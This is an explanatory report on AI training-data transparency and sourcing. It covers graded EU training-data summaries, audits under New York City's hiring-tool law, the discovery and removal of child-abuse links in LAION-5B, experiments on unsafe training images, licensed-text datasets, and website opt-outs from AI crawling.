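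The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. On 7 August, its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its later *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The group thought another 46 models needed a summary and did not have one. These included Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

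The group gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, from A+ down to F.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
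| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and the AI Office may be more lenient. But the good grades show that the template is workable. Most went to open-source developers and to companies such as Bria, which trains on licensed images. These developers risk less by disclosing their data sources than a company facing copyright lawsuits does.

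OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a C+ summary. OpenAI ticked the top size range for text, images, audio and video. For text, that range covers anything above ten trillion tokens, so it doesn't distinguish a model trained on eleven trillion from one trained on a hundred trillion. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of the web, and it doesn't say which versions it used. In the template's field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals".

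OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but in California it says it began collecting data in about 2018. Both could be true if the older pages came from someone else's archive, but readers can't tell whether they did.

The summary is still far more informative than OpenAI's California posting. It discloses that OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data. It also names the crawler, GPTBot, so website owners know which one to block.

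Other summaries have different gaps. AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that Mistral had not named its crawler. Google had used one document for a whole family of models, which makes it hard to tell what data went into each. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which does not establish whether it did. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing sexual images of children.

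### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool's results for bias within the past year. The law does not require an audit of the training data. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

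The auditor calculates the share of people selected from each group, then divides it by the share from the group with the highest rate:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If a tool selects 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Auditors must calculate this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two, but they don't have to calculate it by age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. This can miss a serious disparity if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups with equal shares above the median may have very different shares in the top 5%.

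US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio is also unreliable when the sample is small. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.41 to 1.09, so the tool might slightly favour women. With 1,000 in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.57 to 0.78, which is entirely below the warning line.

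Pooling data from several employers makes the sample larger but can hide what happens at one of them. The city's rules allow pooling if the employer contributes its own data or has not used the tool before. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. At the other employers, the same tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The pooled ratio is 0.93, so a woman applying to the first employer could not tell from it that the tool selects women there at half the rate of men.

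An impact ratio does not measure accuracy, either. In the earlier example of applicants with blue and red shoes, the tool recognised qualified people equally well in both groups, yet its impact ratio for red shoes would be only 24 / 45, or 0.53. A tool could also achieve a perfect ratio by choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is the training data, the label or a real difference between the applicants.

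### How many employers complied

Very few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and publish nothing, and outsiders can't check whether the recruiters do. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because a missing report could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

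Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with bad results also had the strongest reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller (2025) criticized the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

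The low number of complaints is unsurprising, because rejected applicants usually can't know that a tool was involved unless the employer publishes the notice, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't publish it. In the EU, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra is publicly known, so a missing summary is easy to spot. This probably helps explain why the EU rule produced more documents within weeks of enforcement, although the size of the possible fines must matter too.

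### What publication has changed so far

Supporters of disclosure argue that outsiders cannot judge a model without knowing something about its data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", in which a model has already seen the questions used to test it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and that without disclosure nobody outside the company can tell whether it has removed that data.

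These are good arguments for disclosure, but the summaries published so far mostly don't provide the information. Someone worried about weapons can read in the GPT-6 Astra summary that OpenAI filters for "quality and safety", but not which subjects it removed. A Maltese speaker can read that there is "substantial representation across EU official languages", but won't find a figure for Maltese. A novelist can't find out whether a particular book was in the data. Listing the excluded subjects and each language's share of the data would help the first two readers without revealing any sources, so trade secrecy doesn't fully explain the vagueness.

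Even coarse summaries put a company's account on record, so a regulator or court can hold the company to it. OpenAI has stated in a legal filing that its crawler is designed to obey websites' opt-outs, and a website owner whose server logs showed the crawler ignoring an opt-out could cite that statement in a complaint. A named dataset and collection period can also give creators a lead, as Popular AI suggests, even if they can't follow it far.

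Disclosure may also do companies little harm. *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026), which opposes xAI's lawsuit, points out that the company has already posted a summary without apparent harm. But this argument works only for summaries with as little detail as the existing ones. A list of 200,000 domain names could well help a competitor, though it would also be much more useful to everyone else.

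There is little sign yet that either training-data law has changed what developers train on. The only visible effect is that developers publish more summaries, with slightly more detail. But the AI Office has had its powers only since August 2026 and is still investigating compliance. If it required summaries to list real domain names, developers might start to avoid sources they would be ashamed to list.

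All three companies in the first Gender Shades audit of face analysis soon released more accurate versions, although no law made them publish anything. Researchers tested named products on the same faces and published a number that anyone could understand, and the companies had no say in whether they were tested. Local Law 144 also produces a simple number about results, but it lets employers decide whether their tools are covered. A city that wanted better evidence could require every large employer to declare which screening tools it uses, including those it considers exempt, and then choose some for testing.

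## LAION-5B: auditing and cleaning a web-scraped image dataset

LAION-5B is a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION released it in 2022 so that researchers outside the largest companies could train image models. Anyone could download and inspect the whole list, which the public cannot do with the data behind a model such as GPT-6 Astra. People who inspected it found hateful captions and links to images of child sexual abuse.

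### How LAION assembled the dataset

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the process. They started from Common Crawl, the web archive that OpenAI also uses, and looked for images with alt-text, the short description that a web page provides for people who can't see the image. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to check whether each description fitted its image. CLIP turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the similarity between them is

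$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

LAION dropped English image-text pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images. This step improves how well the captions match the images but does little for safety, because a violent photo with an accurate description passes.

Schuhmann and colleagues used CLIP again to remove images that looked illegal. They kept pornography and other offensive material but scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, so that users could decide what to leave out. About 3% of the images counted as unsafe. The researchers strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research.

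Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose parameters anyone can download, was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which Stability AI helped to fund. Google trained its first Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, an earlier release with 400 million image-text pairs. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Imagen's developers found pornography and racist slurs in that data, and Google never released the model.

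### Hateful captions and the effect of size

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a larger dataset contains a larger share of hateful text. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million of the about 2.3 billion captions in the English part of LAION-5B. They used a language classifier to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive, and counted the captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three.

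The share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, an increase of about 15%, or 12% on the most cautious reading of the two confidence intervals. The larger dataset has about 8 million such captions and the smaller one about 1.2 million.

Size may not be the cause, because LAION also lowered its similarity threshold for English pairs from 0.30 to 0.28 and may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The result also depends on a single classifier, which nobody had tested on different varieties of English.

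The audit's finding about filters is more useful for writing a standard. LAION's unsafe score is based only on the image. When the researchers removed every image with a score of 0.5 or more, 0.24% of the remaining captions were hateful. Since so few images score that high, more than half of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with harmless images.

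In a follow-up, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 versions of CLIP trained on one dataset or the other. They showed each model 597 portraits of people with neutral expressions in identical grey T-shirts, and for each portrait had it choose one of eight labels, including "human being", "gorilla" and "criminal".

Training on the larger dataset reduced the share of Black men that one of the smaller models labelled as criminals from 99% to 80%, and the share of Latino men from 98% to 51%. In the largest model design, the same change raised the probability of that label by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. Seven of the eight labels were offensive, so the test exaggerates how often a model would apply an offensive label in ordinary use. Only one large design was available. But the same data had opposite effects on two models, so neither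 result could have been predicted from an audit of the captions alone.

### Links to child sexual abuse images

In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US law forbids most researchers to look at such images, so the search relied on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images.

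As Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, the search had several stages:

- Thiel's team took links that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known abuse material.
- The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the images, checked the matches.
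- The team used the confirmed images' CLIP numbers to find similar entries in the dataset, then sent those to PhotoDNA as well.
- A classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and the Canadian centre checked the likeliest ones.
- Finally, the team compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

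The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead and hash databases are incomplete. Thiel guessed that there were two to five times as many.

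LAION's own filter had missed these images partly because it compared pictures with keywords such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model doesn't really learn. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION could have excluded every known image by working with a child-safety organisation during the crawl.

### The cleaned version

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M as the report came out. Cleaning them safely was difficult because anyone could find the addresses of the abuse images by comparing the old list with a corrected one.

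LAION (2024) announced Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset, the following August. The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed hashes of its own images in 2023 to stop anyone from secretly replacing a linked image, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, or 0.000038% of the dataset, and removed them along with 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

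LAION then removed far more entries than the 2,236 matches. The "research" version omits about 65 million entries that have an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in their captions. The matches are hidden among these, at a rate of roughly one in 29,000. A "research-safe" version lowers the threshold to 0.45 and omits about 176 million entries, which removes most pornography. People who hold an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries that are no longer listed, again without learning which ones led to abuse images.

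LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, and says it refutes claims of many thousands. It is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew about. The hashes LAION matched also change completely if someone resizes or re-saves a picture, so LAION could have missed altered copies. But many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then. Neither LAION's count nor Thiel's establishes how many abuse images the dataset originally linked to.

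Hash matching is still clearly better than what LAION did at first, and a standard could reasonably require it for any web-scraped image dataset. It costs much less than collecting images by consent, as Sony did for FHIBE, and it protects the victims whether or not it changes a model.

### Copies and trained models

Correcting the list doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. LAION urged people with copies to delete or clean them, but it had no way to check whether they did. Some of them also have the images themselves, including ones that have since disappeared from the web.

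Models are even harder to correct. Training stores what a model has learned in its parameters, and the finished model no longer uses the dataset, so deleting an image from the dataset doesn't change the model. To change it, a developer has to alter the parameters or train a new model, and then persuade everyone to stop using the old one.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how difficult it is to withdraw a model after release. Thiel wanted platforms to stop distributing versions without safety measures, and told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models". According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only in late August 2024, eight months after LAION withdrew the data. An article in the AI Incident Database reported that the model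 was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Hugging Face also hosts a copy uploaded by someone other than Runway, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

Regulators can sometimes order a company to destroy a model. 404 Media reported that by late 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had done this in five cases involving improperly obtained data. The remedy works when one company holds the only copy, but regulators can't recall a model from thousands of home computers. Rules about data therefore have to take effect before training for models that anyone can download.

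It is also unclear how much the abuse images affected Stable Diffusion. Thiel accepted that a model can combine what it has learned about children and about adult sexual activity, but thought the abuse images probably had some influence too. If models can combine harmless material in this way, even a perfectly filtered dataset would not make them safe.

### Training image models on different shares of unsafe images

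Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested this directly with legal images. They collected 7.94 million computer-generated pictures with captions and used the LlavaGuard classifier to flag unsafe ones. It flagged 96,000, or 1.2%, in nine categories that included nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of seven versions of the data, with different shares of unsafe images. They repeated unsafe images to reach the highest shares at full scale.

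Each model produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit something unsafe. LlavaGuard judged the results.

| Unsafe share of training data | Training images | Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 million | 0 | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 12,100 | 21.5% |
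| 1.2% | 100,000 | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 96,000 | 26.2% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when those images made up 1.2% of the training data, and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. The models all trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher share also saw unsafe images more often. To test whether this exposure explained the difference, the researchers trained another model on 0.6% unsafe data for twice as long. Doubling the training raised the rate of unsafe outputs only from 18.4% to 18.8%, although this check used a single training run.

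The effect also levels off. Friedrich and colleagues summarised it with a curve, where *p* is the unsafe share of the training data and *q* is the unsafe share of the outputs, both in per cent:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

Half of the possible increase in unsafe outputs has already occurred when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% reduced unsafe outputs by only 0.9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero reduced them by four points. A standard that tolerated 5% unsafe images would therefore achieve very little in this setting.

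With ordinary prompts, about 1% of generated images were unsafe, whatever the training data. Filtering the training data made a difference only when users were trying to get unsafe images. It did not measurably reduce image quality, which is a good argument for doing it. It worked best for nudity and violence. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but removing them had much less effect.

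### What remains at zero

The model trained without any flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues added three more classifiers and removed every image that any of the four flagged, which was 14.7% of the supposedly safe data. The rate fell only to 13.6%.

The researchers also considered whether computer-generated training images were the cause. A model trained on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard classified as safe had a higher rate, 23.1%. The smaller number of images doesn't explain this, since a model trained on only 769,000 safe computer-generated images had a rate of 15.3%.

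Part of the remainder depends on the text encoder, the separate, already trained component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. But when the researchers kept the original encoder and removed the direction in its output that best separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, the rate did not fall.

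Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model composes unsafe scenes from parts that are individually safe. A model that has learned what knives, people and red liquid look like can probably combine them. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others, and did not observe the process inside the model. Their explanation does fit Thiel's account of Stable Diffusion. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined the removal of one such part, images of children, and found that current filtering methods offer limited protection for closed models and none for models whose parameters anyone can download.

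Later training can undo much of the benefit of cleaner data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had classified as safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, nearly the rate that the model trained on 5% unsafe data had before fine-tuning. Models trained on more unsafe data remained worse, but the gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% unsafe data narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Fine-tuning may have made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of whatever a user requested. A company that inspected only the fine-tuning data would have found nothing wrong with it.

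### Larger systems

Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters changed the results little. The unsafe rate was 16.3% with no unsafe training images and 19.7% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe. But both models belong to one family, and a dataset of 8 million images is tiny compared with LAION-5B. Commercial systems also undergo kinds of post-training that the study did not test, and many block prompts or check finished images.

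The exact rates also depend on the classifier used. For the model trained on no unsafe images, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, though it was the lowest among the full-scale models compared under all four. None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary user of a commercial image generator would get an unsafe image.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. This trend can't be attributed to training data, because newer models are also more capable and produce more realistic images, and their developers differ in what they try to prevent. The experiment also can't show how much the abuse images in LAION-5B influenced Stable Diffusion, because the researchers could not legally train a model on such images.

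## Licensed text, opt-outs and labelling work: what ethical sourcing changes

LAION collected its links without asking permission, and most developers of language models have gathered text in much the same way. A few projects have tried to do better by training only on text that its owners have licensed for reuse, or by leaving out websites whose owners object. Developers may owe this to writers and website owners regardless of how it affects the model. Only experiments can show whether it also makes a model safer.

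### What the Common Pile let in

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set out to train a good language model on only public-domain and openly licensed text. They collected about eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of YouTube videos.

A text qualified if it was not under copyright, or if its owner had licensed it for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. The Creative Commons BY licence, which mainly requires credit to the author, meets this test, but licences that forbid commercial use or adapted versions do not.

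Licence notices are hard to trust because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They rejected several existing collections for this reason, including one of YouTube transcripts, and instead hand-picked over 2,000 YouTube channels that release their own material. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only one photo on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything.

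They also refused to treat a dataset's licence as covering its contents. FineWeb, a popular collection of web text, has an open licence, but that licence applies to the collection, not the pages in it. They excluded text generated by other language models too, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed data can produce text that is free to license.

Some licensing mistakes probably remain. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book, and owners may have changed their licences since the researchers collected the data in late 2024. An open licence also isn't quite consent to AI training. Someone who chose one in 2012 agreed to reuse in any medium, but is very unlikely to have considered chatbots.

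The researchers removed duplicates and poor-quality text, which reduced the dataset from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mainly because they kept only about 5% of the code. Patents made up over a third of what was left. To improve the mixture, the researchers cut patents to 4% of the training data and repeated many of the better sources six times, which brought the total to a trillion tokens. Without repetition, the filtered text comes to roughly 460 billion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a model released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion.

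### How models trained on licensed text scored

To compare datasets fairly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models (1.7 billion parameters) on 28 billion tokens from each.

| Training data | Average score | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (unlicensed) | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 |
| OSCAR (unlicensed) | 40.9 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
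| Common Pile, filtered | 40.8 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| The Pile (unlicensed) | 39.6 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 |
| Common Corpus (open) | 37.6 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| KL3M (open, stricter rule) | 36.2 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 |

Models trained on the Common Pile scored higher than those trained on the other open datasets and about the same as those trained on OSCAR, but three points lower than those trained on FineWeb. Their lead in academic knowledge means little, since guessing scores 25%. They did worst on everyday matters. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests everyday situations, depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of these.

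The choice of licence rule can greatly change what a training dataset contains. KL3M excludes text under "share-alike" licences, which require people who adapt a work to share the result on the same terms. That rules out Wikipedia and leaves almost nothing but government documents.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared these with older models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, such as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. The last row of the table leaves out the two coding tests.

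| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | Llama 1 | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
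| Average of the nine other tests | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 |

Comma's overall lead comes from coding. It was slightly behind on everything else, which is still impressive for a model trained without most of the web. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and Qwen3 averaged 71.3 on the same tests. Nobody has shown that licensed text alone can support a model of that quality, let alone a frontier model of 2026. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* also cautions that such benchmarks are little guide to how useful Comma is in practice.

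### How a website opts out

Most web pages have no open licence, so a developer who wants more text than the Common Pile offers has to rely on opt-outs. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file in which a website owner lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. An owner can block OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, and still admit Google's search crawler.

A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), the convention began in 1994 as a guideline, not a binding contract. The large developers' crawlers mostly follow it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), nine AI crawlers visited the test sites over six months, and seven obeyed the file. ByteDance's crawler downloaded the file but ignored it. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers from third-party AI assistants, and 20 never checked the file.

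Kim, Bock and colleagues tracked 130 bots on their university's websites for 40 days in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). The bots were less likely to comply with stricter robots.txt rules, so the file was least effective for site owners who most wanted to keep bots out.

The file has more legal weight in the EU. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that EU copyright law lets developers mine any content they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has objected "by machine-readable means". The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these objections.

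But robots.txt is a clumsy way to object to training. A site can use it to block particular crawlers but not particular uses, and some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. *terms.txt* (2026) points out that these mixed-use bots make more than a third of classified crawler requests, so a small site that blocks training may also disappear from search results. The website also controls the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear in an online magazine can't edit the magazine's robots.txt.

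Several newer formats are meant to fix this. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can refuse training while allowing search. Another, ai.txt, covers finer distinctions, such as whether an AI system may translate or summarise a page. The terms.txt proposal would let a site set a price. All of them work only if developers cooperate, and website owners have barely adopted some of them. Lawenda found that TDMRep, a protocol designed specifically for refusing text and data mining, was the main signal in under 2% of opt-outs.

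### How many sites opt out, and who decides

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by the dataset auditors of the Data Provenance Initiative, found that in less than a year, site owners' robots.txt restrictions on AI had come to cover about 5% of the tokens in major collections, including the widely used web dataset C4. Terms of service restricted nearly 45% of C4's tokens in some way. A crawler can't easily follow conditions written in legal prose, so a developer who obeys every robots.txt file may still be using a lot of text against its owners' stated wishes.

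Large sites restrict crawling far more often than small ones. According to Lawenda's summary of the same audit, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

Lawenda's own survey, from October 2026, covered 3.4 million websites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. It found that 0.7% of the German sites and 3.8% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training. Under 0.1% of sites had an explicit AI opt-out in their terms of service. These figures are lower than the 45% in *Consent in Crisis* partly because that paper counted restrictions of any kind and weighted sites by how much text they supplied.

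In the Czech Republic, 78% of opt-outs came from default settings chosen by a web platform or hosting company. When a company turns the opt-out on by default, it covers 60% to 95% of that company's customers, compared with at most 2.1% when customers have to turn it on themselves.

Many of these opt-outs are therefore weak evidence of what the website's owner wants. The same is true of not opting out, because if hardly anyone changes the setting, a developer can't assume that owners who don't opt out have agreed.

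### Apertus and opt-outs with hindsight

Web datasets combine crawls from many years, and an owner who blocks crawlers today may have allowed them in 2015. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a large image-text dataset built from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt. Yet 353,000 sites in the dataset had robots.txt files that named that crawler. The researchers suspect that owners withdrew consent after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

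Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities, applies the later decision to the earlier crawls. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the method:

- They ranked websites by how much text they contributed, and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
- They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
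- If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
- If they couldn't find a file, they kept the pages.

Honouring opt-outs removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest, which left enough to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This approach clearly allows training at a much larger scale than using only licensed text.

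The successor, Apertus 1.5, added images and audio in 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, could apply opt-outs to images only where a dataset recorded the web page on which an image had appeared. Some datasets record only the address of the server that stores the image, and the researchers noted that filtering these by opt-out was not technically available.

They also calculated how much of one dataset of web pages with images a stricter rule would remove. Removing sites known to have opted out discarded about 2% of it, while keeping only sites in their database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96%. Most of the dataset therefore came from sites whose owners' preferences nobody had looked up, and including them depended on assuming that no recorded opt-out means permission.

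Apertus is not a test of whether a frontier model could follow the same rules. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

### What opt-outs do to representativeness

Opt-outs can skew a dataset as well as shrink it, because some kinds of site opt out more often than others. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

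Suppose that misinformation makes up 10% of the news text in a dataset, and a developer removes every site that blocks any AI crawler. If the sites are all about the same size, misinformation's new share is

$$\frac{0.10\times(1-0.091)}{0.10\times(1-0.091)+0.90\times(1-0.600)}\approx 20\%$$

This case is deliberately simple. News is a small part of most web datasets, and a developer can also remove known misinformation sites. But it shows how a rule that respects owners can make a dataset less reliable, even when everyone follows it. *Consent in Crisis* predicted a similar drift away from news and forums towards older material.

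So far, honouring opt-outs seems to have little effect on models. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters that differed only in whether the data included sites that had opted out. Excluding those sites reduced the share of news and science in the data and increased the share of personal blogs. On ten general tests, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5 and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8. Without one test that had an unusually large difference, the second model would be 0.3 points behind instead of ahead, which suggests there was no real difference.

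Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average was still 42.6, partly because other sites republish the news. After the researchers removed sites that had opted out, the share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.35% to 0.27%. This may help the model, but it doesn't help the newspaper, because an opt-out removes a website from the data but leaves in copies of its articles on other sites.

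Medicine was an exception. Major medical publishers were among the sites that had opted out. When researchers restored their text late in a long training run, the model's score on questions from biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a test of public-health and science claims rose by 2.4 points. These models are small, and several of the researchers also built Apertus, so a test by another group on a larger model would be valuable. The opt-outs also date from January 2025, and reputable news sites had been steadily adding to their block lists.

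### Bartz v. Anthropic: how a company got its books

The outcome of the American case Bartz v. Anthropic depended on how the company had obtained its data. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its chatbot, Claude. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, as the Associated Press reports in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

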